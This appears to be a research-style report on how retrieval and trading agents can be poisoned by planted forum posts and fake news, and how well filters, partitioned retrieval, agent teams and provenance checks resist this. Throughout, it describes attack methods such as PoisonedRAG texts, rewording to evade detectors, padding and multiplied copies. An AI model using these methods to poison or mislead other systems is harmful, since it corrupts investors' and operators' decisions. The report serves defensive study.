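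A filter can make two kinds of mistake. Its *miss rate* is the share of planted text that it lets through, and its *false-positive rate* is the share of genuine text that it flags. Judging a filter requires both rates, because a filter that deletes everything has a miss rate of zero but a false-positive rate of 100%.

### Cleaning a training corpus

Deduplication removes repeated text, but developers often compare whole documents, which misses a claim pasted into 500 otherwise different threads. When Graf and colleagues added document-level deduplication to their simulation of planted comments, it made no difference to how many survived. Comparing individual sentences would catch exact copies, but not versions that a language model had reworded.

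A quality classifier is a small model that scores how closely a page resembles good writing, often using Wikipedia or educational text as the standard. False text can therefore pass if it is well written. In one of Graf and colleagues' trials, GPT-4.1 wrote a comment claiming that gravity does not exist in Australia, and the page containing it scored about 300 times the passing threshold.

Both steps therefore have the same weakness as rewriting pages with a language model, which removes gibberish but keeps most plain claims. Developers built all three to clean up the form of the text, and none can determine whether a utility signed a contract with Larkmoor.

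Graf and colleagues suggest filtering comments separately from the rest of a page, or removing them altogether. They also suggest comparing copies of a page from different crawls and treating newly added comments as riskier. They tested neither idea. Removing comments would suit a developer who wants a model to learn general knowledge, but a developer who wants it to learn how investors talk would lose the most useful text. Comparing crawls would also flag every honest new comment.

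### Finding coordinated accounts

A platform or data vendor can also examine the accounts that post. Three common signals are timing, shared text and account age. If twenty week-old accounts praise Larkmoor within a minute of each other in nearly the same words, they probably belong to one campaign.

Each signal can have an innocent cause, and attackers can avoid each one. Real shareholders also post within minutes of each other when a company publishes its results, and many of them quote the same press release. An attacker can use a language model to word each account's posts differently. The peptide sellers on Reddit used accounts with long, ordinary histories and paid real people to post. If one person invents the Larkmoor contract and posts it once, there is no coordination to find.

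The accuracy of these methods on financial posts is also hard to measure, because nobody has a reliable list of which accounts worked together. Cresci and colleagues studied stock promotion on Twitter, and Twitter later suspended 37% of the accounts that their program had classified as automated. The other 63% could be false positives or accounts that Twitter missed, so the suspensions can't give an error rate. Bots that write original posts should also be harder to detect than the retweeting bots of 2017.

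Investors need to know whether a post is honest, but even a perfect bot detector could only identify whether it was automated. It would flag an account that automatically reposts company announcements and miss a shareholder who types a lie by hand.

### Perplexity

Once a system has retrieved a passage, the cheapest test is its perplexity, which measures how surprising the text is to a language model. For a passage of *n* words:

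perplexity = exp(−(1/n) × Σ ln p(wᵢ | w₁ … wᵢ₋₁))

Here p(wᵢ | w₁ … wᵢ₋₁) is the probability the model gave to each word, given the words before it. If the model gave every word a probability of 1 in 20, the perplexity is 20. A perplexity filter removes passages that score above some limit, and random characters score far higher than 20. This works against attacks that use a computer search to build strings that rank well but read as gibberish.

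Perplexity filters are poor at detecting planted text written in ordinary sentences. In their deep-research study, Zhang and colleagues compared 300 search snippets containing planted text with 300 genuine snippets of the same length. They scored each method by its AUROC, the chance that it ranks a random planted snippet as more suspicious than a random genuine one. Random guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect detector scores 1. Perplexity scored 0.675, and two related measures scored 0.615 and 0.650.

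Even those weak scores depend on treating *fluent* text as suspicious. The planted snippets had lower perplexity than the genuine ones, probably because GPT-4o-mini wrote them. The usual filter removes high-perplexity text, so it would remove real users' posts first. Reversing the filter would mostly catch people who write carefully or use AI to tidy their posts.

The result also depends on who wrote the test material. In *Ranking Is Not Deciding*, Kumar and Sahaym (2026) tested a perplexity filter with a limit intended to reject about 1% of genuine passages. It missed all the planted texts released with PoisonedRAG for Natural Questions, but only 6% of the medical texts that Kumar and Sahaym generated from the same attack's template. *Towards Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026), a review of these defences, concludes that perplexity screening is largely ineffective against stealthy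 planted text.

### Asking a language model to judge

A language model can read each passage and judge whether it looks planted, which takes one extra model call per passage. For the three open-source research agents, Zhang and colleagues calculated that screening only user-generated content would add 7–11% to the number of calls, while screening every retrieved page would add 33–61%. A small dedicated classifier would need less computing power, but Zhang and colleagues point out that there is no labelled collection of planted and genuine posts to train one on. The classifier might also discard honest posts that happen to recommend a product.

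They did not measure such a judge's accuracy, but Zhang and Stadie did, using news passages from their forecasting experiment. They showed a model each passage by itself, along with the date of the forecast, and asked whether the passage was fabricated.

| Model | Fabricated passages flagged | Genuine passages flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 100% | 53% |
| GPT-5.6 | 100% | 42% |
| GLM-5.3 Flash | 92% | 20% |
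| Claude Sonnet 5 | 100% | 68% |
| All four | 98% | 46% |

The models flagged so much genuine news because it described events after their training ended, which they had no way to check. When Zhang and Stadie told the models that exactly one of five passages was fabricated, information a real system never gets, the models picked the right one 94% of the time. They could therefore find the most suspicious passage in a group, but could not determine whether any of the passages were false.

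Zhang and Stadie then used the judge as a filter in the single-retrieval system, with every model except Claude. It removed 99.7% of the invented articles, and the share of opposing forecasts that reversed fell from 74% to 23%, about the rate at which forecasts reversed by chance. The filter also removed 34% of the genuine passages, and in 5% of cases it left the forecaster with no text.

The filter changed the forecasts even when there was no attack. Turning it on altered 27% of the decisions, compared with 18% for running the unfiltered system again. Of the original forecasts that were large enough to act on, only 37% stayed that large and kept the same direction. Accuracy did not measurably fall, but it was already close to chance, so it had little room to fall.

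The filter was much weaker against genuine articles with one fact changed. It removed only 35% of them, and they reversed 32% of opposing forecasts whether the filter was on or off. Altered articles are less persuasive than invented ones, so the filter still cut the attacker's best result from 74% to 32%. In the Larkmoor case, a post that exaggerated a small contract the company really had won would be harder to catch. None of these tests used forum posts, which often lack the names, dates and sources that a judge might use.

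### Filters built to recognise an attack

*TRIS* (Bin Munir, Ononto and colleagues, 2026) combines three checks in one filter. The first groups the retrieved passages by meaning and keeps the largest group. The second removes any passage whose opening words closely match the question, because PoisonedRAG texts usually begin by repeating it. In the third, a language model answers the question from memory, then rejects passages that clearly contradict its answer unless there is evidence of a real update.

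The filter test used 100 questions from each of three general question sets, with five planted texts per question. The table shows how often the attack succeeded on Natural Questions. Its two rows come from separate runs.

| Planted text | No filter | First two checks | All three checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repeats the question | 67% | 3% | 9% |
| Rewords the question | 45% | 32% | 15% |

In the first row, the second check alone cut the attack's success to 4%. Rewording the question defeated that check, and the system still retrieved nearly all the planted texts. The third check then halved the attack's success and raised the share of correct answers from 43% to 61%, but it added 16–19 seconds per question. The second row is the better guide for Larkmoor, because someone posting about it doesn't know what investors will ask and would describe the contract in their own words.

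The first check also discarded a lot of genuine text. With reworded attacks, it removed an average of 17 of the 50 retrieved passages, including about half of the five planted texts and almost a third of the genuine ones. When the system retrieved only five passages, the attack succeeded 85–93% of the time, because five passages are too few to group reliably. A search about a small company may not find many more than that.

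Bin Munir and colleagues did not test their filter against an attacker who knows which model does the grouping, or one who knows all the filter's settings. They also found that their filter and an older one, TrustRAG, performed about equally well against attackers who reworded their texts when TrustRAG's similar language-model check was turned on.

Many other filters have a weakness similar to the second check's. Kumar and Sahaym examined 21 published evaluations of defences and confirmed that eight used planted texts containing the exact question. Another five used texts that stood out in other ways, such as by their length or by repeating a passage up to ten times. Kumar and Sahaym then removed only the question from PoisonedRAG's texts. The system still retrieved 93% of them, but the miss rate of a filter called RAGuard rose from 19% to 76%.

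Twelve of the 21 evaluations gave no false-positive rate for the filter as a user would run it. Kumar and Sahaym measured some of the missing rates, averaging each over four collections, one of them financial.

| Filter | What it looks for | Genuine passages flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Perplexity | Surprising text | 0.3% |
| RAGDefender | Groups of very similar passages | 5.7% |
| RAGuard | Uneven fluency, or unusual similarity to the question | 9.8% |
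| TrustRAG, first stage | Clusters of similar passages | 24.4% |
| Consistency check | Passages that contradict each other | 42.0% |

The last row is a warning for financial tools, because honest analysts contradict each other all the time.

A filter can also have a good AUROC and still miss most poisoned text. Kumar and Sahaym padded planted medical texts with shuffled words until they were as long as genuine ones. Their own experimental filter still ranked planted texts as more suspicious than genuine ones, with an AUROC of 0.953. But after padding, 98.6% of the planted texts scored below the limit for removal, so the filter missed them. Moving the limit to allow 5% false positives cut the miss rate to 32%, but an operator would need to know about the attack to choose that limit.

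Filters miss even more poisoned text when attackers know more about the system. *Protection Is Not One Event* (2026), a survey of defences, cites miss rates of up to about 96% when the attacker can use the retriever's internal numbers. Few forum users could do that against a commercial tool. *Cordon-MAS* (2026) argues that newer filters, including some that monitor a model's internal activity, all assume that planted text looks different in some way, and that an attacker can work to remove the difference.

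Filters can also cause errors. *Prevented is Not Protected* (Dahal and Xiong, 2026) compared answers to the same questions with and without a defence, and found that the defended system sometimes gave the attacker's answer when the undefended system had not. One possible reason is that the filter removed genuine passages that had kept the answer correct.

Checking the finished report doesn't solve the problem either. Zhang and colleagues compared each successfully attacked report with the clean report on the same question. The two were more alike than clean reports on related questions were, because the attack changed only a sentence or two. An operator also wouldn't normally have the clean report for comparison.

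### When planted posts are rare

Suppose that 1 post in 1,000 is planted, and that a filter catches 90% of planted posts and wrongly flags 5% of genuine ones. On 10,000 posts, it would do this:

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planted | 9 | 1 | 10 |
| Genuine | about 500 | about 9,490 | 9,990 |

Only 9 of the roughly 509 flagged posts are planted, or about 1.8%. In general, if *b* is the share of posts that are planted:

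P(planted | flagged) = (b × catch rate) / (b × catch rate + (1 − b) × false-positive rate)

With these numbers, the share of flagged posts that are planted is 0.0009 / (0.0009 + 0.04995) ≈ 0.018. A moderator would have to read about 57 flagged posts to find each planted one.

The filter has some use because it removes nine of the ten planted posts. A sentiment feed that averages thousands of posts about Apple could delete all 509 flagged posts and hardly change its score, provided the wrongly flagged posts are no more positive or negative than the rest. But the feed's owner couldn't fairly ban 509 users on this evidence.

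The share of flagged posts that are actually planted also depends on the company. If three of the ten posts about Larkmoor in a week are planted, about 89% of the posts the same filter flags will be planted. An alarm about an obscure stock therefore deserves more attention than one about Apple, though the operator has to guess *b*, the share of all posts that are planted, in both cases.

Zhang and Stadie's judge models had a higher false-positive rate than this example assumes. In their test, one in five passages was fabricated, as were about 35% of the passages the models flagged. If only one in 1,000 passages had been fabricated, the share among flagged passages would have been about 0.2%.

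### Why breaking news suffers most

These calculations assume that every genuine post is equally likely to be flagged, but the first report of a real event is much more likely to be flagged than a routine one. Like a planted report, it describes something new to the model, may have only one source, and has little support in other passages.

Zhang and Stadie's filter removed 47% of the genuine fresh articles they used as a comparison. If one of 100 such reports were invented, the filter would probably remove it and about 46 true ones. If a utility really did sign a contract with Larkmoor, an agent using this filter would have an almost even chance of missing the news, which could matter more than a year of routine posts.

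TRIS, by contrast, keeps a passage when the language model in its third check can't answer the question. Bin Munir and colleagues tested ten questions about events after the model's training ended. The third check removed none of the 50 genuine passages, but it also offered no protection against planted texts. The first two checks removed all 30 planted texts, but rewording the texts weakens those checks.

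A filter that relies on a model's memory must therefore either discard much of the true news or let false news through. An operator could choose which error to accept for each task. Wrongly discarding a report does little harm if a tool is summarising last year's results, but a trading agent that misses real news of fraud may keep shares that its owner would want to sell.

### Leaving forums out

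The simplest filter blocks whole websites, regardless of what each post claims. Zhang and colleagues blocked the eight platforms they had counted as user-generated content and ran all their questions through Co-STORM again. Blocking stops an attack that depends on those sites. The agent didn't search for replacements, so the average report used 10.2 web pages instead of 12.5. It was also about 6% shorter.

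A language model graded the reports from 1 to 5, and the average fell from 4.30 to 4.26. The drop is small, but Zhang and colleagues warn that the grade mostly reflects how well the agent's model writes. A report could lose the only first-hand account of a broker refusing withdrawals and still get the same grade for coverage and relevance. They also tested only Co-STORM. OmniThink reads fewer pages, so its reports might lose more quality.

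Blocking only stops text from the sites on the list. Their list didn't include X, StockTwits or small investor forums, and no such list would stop a false press release or a forum rumour that a news site repeats.

For an agent that places orders based on company facts, blocking forums is probably still worthwhile. Filings and news cover most of what it needs, and a missed rumour usually matters less than a false contract. Blocking forums isn't an option for a sentiment feed such as ICE's, whose clients pay for Reddit posts. ICE has to filter the posts individually or limit how much any one of them can change a score.

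## Does combining many sources limit the damage?

An operator can also limit how much any one text changes the output, without deciding which texts are false. In *partitioned retrieval*, the system divides its evidence into parts, answers the question from each part alone, and combines the answers so that a few bad ones can't determine the result.

### Why the median helps, and when it fails

Suppose a system divides its news archive into five parts and uses each part to forecast Larkmoor's return for next week. Four parts give +0.8%, +0.9%, +1.0% and +1.2%. The fifth contains an invented report that Larkmoor's meters failed a safety test, and gives −6.0%.

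mean = (0.8 + 0.9 + 1.0 + 1.2 − 6.0) / 5 = −0.42

median of (−6.0, 0.8, 0.9, 1.0, 1.2) = +0.9

The false report turns the mean negative but hardly affects the median. Even if the fifth part forecast −60%, the median would still be +0.9%.

If planted text also reaches the part that gave +1.2%, and that part gives −6.0% too, the median falls only to +0.8%. With a third poisoned part, the median becomes −6.0%. In general, the median stays within the range of the clean answers as long as fewer than half the parts contain planted text. When more than half do, the median can be worse than the mean. With three poisoned parts, for example, the mean would be −3.26% if the two clean parts gave +0.8% and +0.9%.

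Taking the median also filters out a lone true report. If the meters really had failed the test and only one outlet had reported it, the system would still forecast a gain.

### Certified versions for written answers

Written answers can't be combined by taking a median, as numbers can. *Certifiably Robust RAG against Retrieval Corruption* (Xiang, Wu and colleagues, 2024) introduced RobustRAG, which has a language model answer from each passage separately and then combines the answers in one of two ways. One method keeps the keywords that enough answers share. The other writes the combined answer one token at a time, and accepts the most likely token only if it leads the runner-up by a set margin. Each passage has limited influence on that margin, so a few bad passages can't overcome a large lead.

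RobustRAG's certificate applies to one question at a time. It assumes that the attacker controls at most a fixed number of the retrieved passages but can write anything in them. For questions that pass the check, it proves that the answer's score will stay above a stated level. Calculating the score requires the correct answer, so the certificate shows how a system performs on test questions, but an investor can't use it to check whether today's answer about Larkmoor is safe.

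The token method also drops any passage that would probably lead the model to answer "I don't know". If nine of ten passages don't mention a contract and the tenth is the planted post, the post could be the only passage left.

*RAGSentinel* (Quan, Gao and colleagues, 2026) uses agreement between documents to choose which ones the answering model receives. A separate small model processes the question alone and then with each document, and the system records how each document shifts the small model's internal numbers. The system subtracts the average shift from each one, finds the centre of the results, and removes documents whose results lie far from that centre or from their neighbours. The answering model then receives at most half of the retrieved documents.

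The RAGSentinel theorem guarantees that this selection contains exactly half of the retrieved documents, rounded up, and that none of them are poisoned. It doesn't guarantee a correct answer. The theorem assumes that fewer than half of the retrieved documents are poisoned, that the genuine ones produce similar shifts, and that each poisoned one produces a clearly different shift. Quan and colleagues don't claim that every false document meets the last condition.

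The theorem requires the genuine shifts to be very similar to one another. With one poisoned document among ten, subtracting the average leaves the centre of the genuine shifts one tenth as far from zero as it is from the poisoned shift. The theorem requires the centre's distance from zero to exceed 1.25 times the widest gap between any two genuine shifts. That gap must therefore be less than 8% (0.1 ÷ 1.25) of the distance from the centre to the poisoned shift, which seems unlikely for ordinary articles about a company.

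The filter still worked well in experiments, so the experiments are better evidence for it than the theorem is. The table shows results for Mistral-7B, a small open model, with one PoisonedRAG text among ten retrieved documents. Accuracy is the share of questions answered correctly without an attack.

| | Natural Questions: accuracy | Natural Questions: attack success | HotpotQA: accuracy | HotpotQA: attack success |
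|---|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 71% | 40% | 73% | 60% |
| RobustRAG | 64% | 11% | 57% | 30% |
| RAGSentinel | 69% | 4% | 68% | 9% |

RobustRAG lost more accuracy on HotpotQA, probably because those questions require facts from several articles and RobustRAG processes each passage separately. The same problem arises when an investor asks how a new contract affects a company's debt. RobustRAG also took about three seconds per question on Natural Questions, compared with one second for RAGSentinel and half a second without a defence.

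RAGSentinel reduced accuracy by an amount that varied by model. With Llama 3.1 8B, accuracy on MS-MARCO without an attack fell from 86% to 72%. With Mistral-7B, attacks succeeded less than 14% of the time when two of the ten documents were poisoned. When about four were poisoned, the attacker's wrong answers outnumbered correct ones, even though most of the documents were still genuine.

Other researchers have tried to reduce these drawbacks. *ReliabilityRAG* gives priority to more reliable documents and aims to work better for long answers. *PRA-RAG*, by Tan, Zheng and colleagues, offers another provable method, intended partly for subjects the language model has little information about, so it would suit recent company news.

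### Eight parts of a news archive

Zhang and Stadie tested partitioned retrieval on their stock forecasts. They divided the archive into eight parts, made one forecast from each, and took the median. When one part contained the false article, 14% of opposing forecasts reversed, compared with 82% when all eight runs read it. On ForecastBench questions, where the systems searched for themselves, partitioning reduced reversals from 22% to 14%. This gain was much smaller because the ordinary system often missed the article.

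The defence failed against four articles that described the same invented event from different angles. Reversals rose from 15% to 38%, compared with a rise from 20% to 33% for an ordinary group of eight forecasts on the same questions. Lu and Zhang also found that an attacker can bypass the use of separate answers by supplying most of the articles.

Partitioning makes copies more useful to an attacker. Copies compete with each other in a single search but not when they are in different parts, where each also faces only about an eighth of the genuine news. On ForecastBench, four plain paraphrases raised reversals under partitioning from 14% to 34%.

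The test may also have separated the evidence less cleanly than Zhang and Stadie intended. They write that one article can reach at most one of the eight runs (12.5%), but on average 14.2% of runs retrieved it. This is probably because they assigned 220-word passages to parts, so passages from one article could end up in different parts. An operator could avoid this by assigning all of an article's passages to the same part. Keeping everything from one publisher together might also help against copies, but they did not test that.

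### Adding a filter, and what it costs

Zhang and Stadie then ran their language-model filter inside each part. On its own, the filter had missed most genuine articles with one altered fact. The table shows how often the attacks reversed opposing forecasts when the systems did their own searches. When the ordinary group of eight was run again with no planted article, it reversed 9% of such forecasts.

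| Planted articles | Partitioning alone | Partitioning and filter |
|---|---|---|
| 1 invented | 15.4% | 10.6% |
| 4 invented, different angles | 38.5% | 10.6% |
| 4 altered | 16.7% | 7.1% |
| 8 altered | 18.5% | 14.3% |
| 16 altered | 25.9% | 17.9% |

With four articles, the defences compensated for each other's weaknesses. The filter caught the invented copies, and too few altered articles got through to control the median. With sixteen, 38% of runs still contained an altered copy after filtering, which counted as beating the defence under a rule Zhang and Stadie had set in advance.

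The defence still has some value, since over 80% of opposing forecasts held. Sixteen altered articles are also harder to place in an archive than one invented report. But Zhang and Stadie did not optimise the articles to get past the filter, so a more determined attacker might need fewer. The test covered only 42 questions, and the increase from using sixteen articles instead of four could plausibly be anywhere from 2 to 20 percentage points.

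The protection adds computation and changes decisions even when nobody attacks. Each forecast takes 48 model calls instead of one, with 40 to check passages and eight to make forecasts. The filter discarded 39% of the genuine news passages it checked. The combined defence changed 29% of the ordinary group's decisions, while rerunning that group changed 9%. The share of forecasts too small to act on rose from 62% to 76%.

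Partitioning alone also reduced the response to genuine new articles by about a third. A cautious investor might accept fewer trades in return for protection, but the tool would lose much of its value for someone who bought it to react quickly to news.

This form of partitioning also requires the operator to control the index. A bank can divide its own archive before anyone searches it, but the operator of an agent that uses Google can't do the same to Google's index. The AIA and Grok designs, which found the false article most often, search the open web, so their operators could use the filter but not the partitioning.

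### Teams of agents

Several agents can check each other's work, but this isn't partitioned retrieval if they all read the same feed. Wang and Saxena compared their single trading agent with three kinds of team. In the linear team, a news analyst reports to a risk evaluator, which reports to a trader. In the star team, three analysts report to an aggregator, which sends the trader a combined assessment. In the debate team, three analysts debate over two rounds, and the trader acts on the full discussion.

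The experiment covered eight stocks, with one planted text of each type and five runs per combination. The table shows how often the planted text changed the choice to buy, sell or hold.

| Planted text | Single agent | Linear | Star | Debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One false event | 100% | 12% | 12% | 100% |
| Vague change in sentiment | 38% | 3% | 0% | 20% |
| One-sided evidence | 62% | 47% | 20% | 88% |
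| Invented indicators | 88% | 28% | 3% | 78% |
| Several sources that appear to agree | 88% | 53% | 10% | 88% |
| Average | 75% | 28% | 9% | 74% |

In the debate team, the analysts' exchange made a false claim look like a consensus, whereas the trader in the star team received a more cautious assessment and usually did not act on the claim. The false story still appeared in an analyst's, evaluator's or aggregator's output in every run of all three teams, so the star team's protection came from the last step.

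A team could get a low score by rarely trading, so Wang and Saxena also compared each team's decisions with its own decisions without planted text. On this measure, the averages were 31% for the linear team, 9.5% for the star and 84% for the debate. Without an attack, the star and the single agent agreed on all eight decisions, but only one of those was a trade, so their agreement is little evidence of whether the star would act on a true report of an executive's arrest.

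Sua and colleagues tried several designs in their Apple test. In each team, a social analyst read the planted posts while the other analysts read news and company accounts. The table shows how much consistently negative posts changed the month's return across all five proportions of planted posts.

| Design | GPT-4o-mini, points | Qwen2.5-7B, points |
|---|---|---|
| Single agent | −5.2 to −6.2 | −4.5 to −5.2 |
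| One coordinator | −0.6 to −4.4 | −1.5 to −6.1 |
| Two coordinators | −0.3 to −2.4 | −1.5 to −2.1 |
| One bullish and one bearish coordinator | −0.1 to −1.3 | +0.4 to −0.9 |
| Three coordinators with overlapping roles | +0.1 to −1.1 | +0.2 to −0.8 |

In the three-coordinator design, a final agent gives less weight to views that differ from the others. One coordinator hardly changed its forecast under attack, presumably the one that focused on news and company accounts. The design resembles partitioned retrieval because part of the system uses evidence the attacker hasn't reached.

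The bullish and bearish coordinators also did well, even though both received the social analyst's report, so having agents argue is not necessarily a mistake. The analysts in Wang and Saxena's debate could converge on the false story, whereas Sua and colleagues required one coordinator to look for reasons to buy and the other for reasons to sell.

Neither study shows which design is best. In Sua and colleagues' test, a team that took smaller positions would lose less whether or not it resisted the posts. Wang and Saxena report that Na and colleagues tested four ways of connecting trading agents and concluded that none was inherently robust.

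### Averages in a sentiment feed

A sentiment feed can use the same principle without another language model by changing how it averages posts. It can take the median score or a trimmed mean, which drops a fixed share of the highest and lowest scores before averaging the rest. It can also cap how much one account contributes, which stops a single user from raising a score by posting repeatedly.

In this invented example, ten honest users each post once about Larkmoor, on a scale from −1 (very negative) to +1 (very positive):

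−0.5, −0.4, −0.3, −0.2, −0.1, −0.1, 0, +0.1, +0.2, +0.3

A promoter then adds posts that each score +1. The trimmed mean drops the highest-scoring and lowest-scoring fifths of posts, each rounded down to a whole number. The cap replaces all of an account's posts with their average, so each account counts once.

| Posts in the feed | Mean | Trimmed mean | Median |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten honest posts | −0.10 | −0.10 | −0.10 |
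| Plus ten from one account, no cap | +0.45 | +0.53 | +0.65 |
| Plus ten from one account, with cap | 0.00 | −0.06 | −0.10 |
| Plus one each from three accounts | +0.15 | +0.10 | 0.00 |
| Plus one each from ten accounts | +0.45 | +0.53 | +0.65 |

When a user posts ten times, the per-user cap matters more than the choice of average. The cap keeps the median from moving at all. Without it, planted posts make up half the feed and shift the median even further than the mean. If the feed's operator anonymises the accounts before selling the data, as ICE does, only the operator can apply the cap.

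An attacker can get around the cap by using more accounts. Ten accounts that post once each raise the score as much as one uncapped account that posts ten times. To control the median, an attacker needs about as many accounts as there are honest users. That means ten for Larkmoor but thousands for Apple, which would give software that detects coordinated accounts more data to analyze.

An attacker who plants fewer than half of the posts can still move the median. If 30% of posts are planted and all are extremely negative, the median falls from the middle of the honest scores to about their 29th percentile. That shift is limited, whereas Sua and colleagues' one-coordinator team was already losing about three points of return at the same share.

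A feed that resists a few extreme posts is also slower to reflect real news. If two Larkmoor customers report a genuine fault while eight other users are still discussing last month's results, a median may hardly change. An operator could publish the mean, the median and the number of separate accounts, so that clients can see when a few strong opinions are shifting the average.

The tool could also withhold scores for companies that too few accounts discuss. With a minimum of 50 accounts, Larkmoor's ten honest users would produce no score. But a promoter could reach the minimum by adding 40 accounts, and those accounts would then determine the score.

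## Can provenance separate a genuine source from a planted one?

A false report that police have arrested a chief executive can match a true one word for word. Wang and Saxena argue that a filter examining only the text of one item can't reliably separate the two, because the difference lies outside the text. An operator can instead check *provenance*, which is verifiable information about who published a text, when, and whether it has changed since.

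Provenance doesn't show whether the text is true. If the user who invented the Larkmoor contract posted about it under a verified name, a provenance check would confirm that this person wrote the post and that nobody has edited it, even though the contract doesn't exist.

Checking only that a post came from a genuine account also fails when someone has hijacked that account. On 9 January 2024, someone took over the SEC's account on X and announced that the regulator had approved funds that hold bitcoin. Bitcoin rose by more than $1,000, then fell when the SEC denied the report. A program that relied on this check alone would have accepted both this post and the Associated Press hoax.

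### Signed text

The best-known standard for signing content is *Content Credentials*, from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), an industry group that includes Adobe, Google and Microsoft. A program records statements about a file, such as who made it, and signs them with a secret key. Anyone can check the signature with the matching public key. The record also contains a cryptographic hash, a short fingerprint computed from the content, which no longer matches if someone changes a word.

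*Authenticated Contradictions from Desynchronized Provenance and Watermarking* (2026) points out that a valid signature links the statements in a file's provenance record to a key but doesn't make them true. An attacker can also strip the record and attach a new one with different statements.

C2PA started with images and video, but version 2.4 has three ways to attach a provenance record to text. *Reference implementation for embedding C2PA manifests in text using Unicode variation selectors* describes them. It is the documentation for a free library from Encypher, a company that also sells signing services. On a web page, the record goes in code that browsers don't display. In computer code and similar files, it goes in a comment. In plain text, it becomes a string of invisible characters after the last word, so it can survive copying and pasting.

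All three are awkward to apply to forum threads. A signature covering a whole page would stop matching whenever someone replied, so the forum would have to sign each post separately. If a retrieval system cut a long post into passages, only the last passage would keep the invisible characters that hold the record. A tool that deletes invisible characters to stop hidden-text attacks would also delete the record.

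According to *c2pa_unstructured_text*, the documentation for another library, the standard reserves the invisible method for cases where nothing else is feasible. In *Embedded Metadata in “Plain” Text*, a paper for the committee that maintains the Unicode character standard, Constable and Hadley (2026) say the method breaks Unicode's rules for these characters but is unlikely to disrupt search or display.

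Adoption is further along for pictures. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) reports that Leica released the first consumer camera with C2PA credentials in October 2023, and that Adobe's software and some image generators now add them. But credentials are optional, and screenshots and most uploads remove them, so a tool that rejected every unsigned post would reject almost everything on a forum. *Trustworthy synthetic visual media* (2026) recommends treating an image's origin as unresolved if the credential is missing, and treating a mismatch as a reason to investigate.

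Companies could sign their own announcements, but Golaszewski, Krawetz and colleagues (2026), in *Verifying Provenance of Digital Media*, advise against relying on the C2PA provenance standard for financial disclosures yet. They found that approved validation tools aren't required to check whether a signing certificate has been revoked. For example, a Nikon camera signed an AI-generated image, and Nikon revoked the camera's certificate in November 2025. Months later, an Adobe tool still reported the signature as valid, while another tool reported it as invalid.

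Golaszewski and colleagues also replaced the timestamp on a signed image, and the checking tools did not detect the change. A false date on market news could make an announcement seem to come before a price rise that it actually followed. Their examples are all images, but signed text relies on the same certificates and timestamps.

### Official filings

An agent can also check a claim against EDGAR, the SEC's public database of company filings, where an ordinary forum user can't post. Wang and Saxena propose letting an agent act only on claims that the company itself has attested, for example in an EDGAR filing. An agent that read the Larkmoor post would look for a filing about the contract, find none, and not buy. They didn't test the proposal, and they write that the infrastructure it needs doesn't exist yet.

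A missing filing is weak evidence that a claim is false. American companies report certain major events on Form 8-K, generally within four business days. These include important contracts outside the ordinary course of business. Larkmoor's ordinary business is selling water meters, so a genuine contract with a utility might never appear on an 8-K.

False filings are rare, but they happen. In May 2015 someone used EDGAR to announce a fake takeover bid for the cosmetics company Avon. An agent that trusted every EDGAR filing would have bought Avon's shares, which jumped before the company denied the bid.

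### A second source

Wang and Saxena also suggest acting only when independent news feeds agree. Suppose each of two outlets would repeat a false claim 10% of the time. If they check it independently, both will repeat it 1% of the time, but if the second outlet copies the first, both will repeat it 10% of the time and the second report adds no evidence.

In August 2000, a fake press release about Emulex, a maker of network equipment, went out through a wire service. Financial news services repeated it, which contributed to the company losing $2.2 billion of its market value in 16 minutes. An agent that needed two outlets to agree would soon have found two, even though their reports came from the same fake release.

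In *Trading Agents or Market Crashers?*, Wang and Saxena showed that press release and three later hoaxes, each labelled with its original source, to three language models that each held a simulated position. All three models sold everything every time they were shown the press release. After the AP tweet and a false 2023 report of an explosion at the Pentagon, the DeepSeek and Gemini models sold in 90–99% of decisions. GPT-5.6 Luna nearly always held, usually explaining that the report needed confirmation.

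The fourth hoax, a fake Eli Lilly tweet from 2022, made Gemini sell in 97% of decisions and Luna in none. The four hoaxes reached the public through a hacked news account, fake verified accounts and a press-release wire. Wang and Saxena therefore expect that checking only the source label would have caught none of them.

They also simulated corroboration in a market where 400 agents traded one stock. Without controls, a fake headline lowered the price by about 9.6% on average. When the agents needed a second source, the price fell by only 0.1%, about the same as with no agents. This result follows from the design, since they assumed that the fake headline had no second source.

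When corroboration failed for a random half of the agents, the price still fell by at least 5% in 88% of runs. Automatic trading halts and loss limits outside the language model prevented those crashes. The simulated stock was thinly traded, so it would probably take many more agents to push a large company's shares down as far.

#### Do published trading systems make these checks?

Wang and Saxena correctly claim that none of 15 academic trading designs both verifies the origin of news and cross-checks it. The full review found even less protection, as none of the 15 papers describes either check. Seven describe no control over the quality of their information. The review gives another six partial credit because their agents vote, debate or combine evidence in some other structured way. The last two use curated or simulated inputs.

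The ratings are based on what each paper describes, so a running system might have a check that its paper omits. Both statements of the finding come from Wang and Saxena, so one doesn't independently confirm the other. A language model that rated the same designs on all nine of the review's criteria disagreed with the human ratings 53% of the time. Wang and Saxena conclude that detailed scoring still needs human experts.

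#### Weighting sources by their record

A tool can also give more weight to accounts whose past claims proved correct. A simple estimate of an account's reliability is:

reliability = (correct claims + 1) / (checked claims + 20)

An account's score is its number of correct claims plus 1, divided by its total number of claims plus 20. A new account therefore starts at 1/20, or 5%, and an account with 60 correct claims out of 62 scores 61/82, or about 74%. The operator chooses the added numbers, and one who trusts newcomers more would use a number smaller than 20.

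An attacker can repost true news for months to build a good record, then post one lie. Buying or stealing an established account is quicker. The formula also credits a correct report of a dividend as much as a correct report of a fraud.

The operator should do this calculation in the program rather than in the language model, because models can ignore a publisher's name or give too much weight to a repeated claim. Wang and Saxena outline a trust score based on market indicators, a table of companies and agreement between sources. The score would limit how much one item could change a position, but they report no results for it.

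### "Police have arrested the chief executive"

Suppose a forum post says that police arrested Larkmoor's chief executive overnight, and an agent holds $10,000 of the shares. These are plausible results for each check, not measured response times:

| Check | After one minute | After one hour | After one day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signature and account | Unsigned post from an existing account | The same | The same, unless the owner reports a stolen account |
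| Poster's record | Too short to judge | The same | The same, though moderators may have removed the post |
| EDGAR | No filing | Probably no filing | Probably no filing, even if the arrest happened |
| Independent source | Nothing | Copies of the post, perhaps a company statement | If true, perhaps a police statement or local news report; if false, perhaps a denial |

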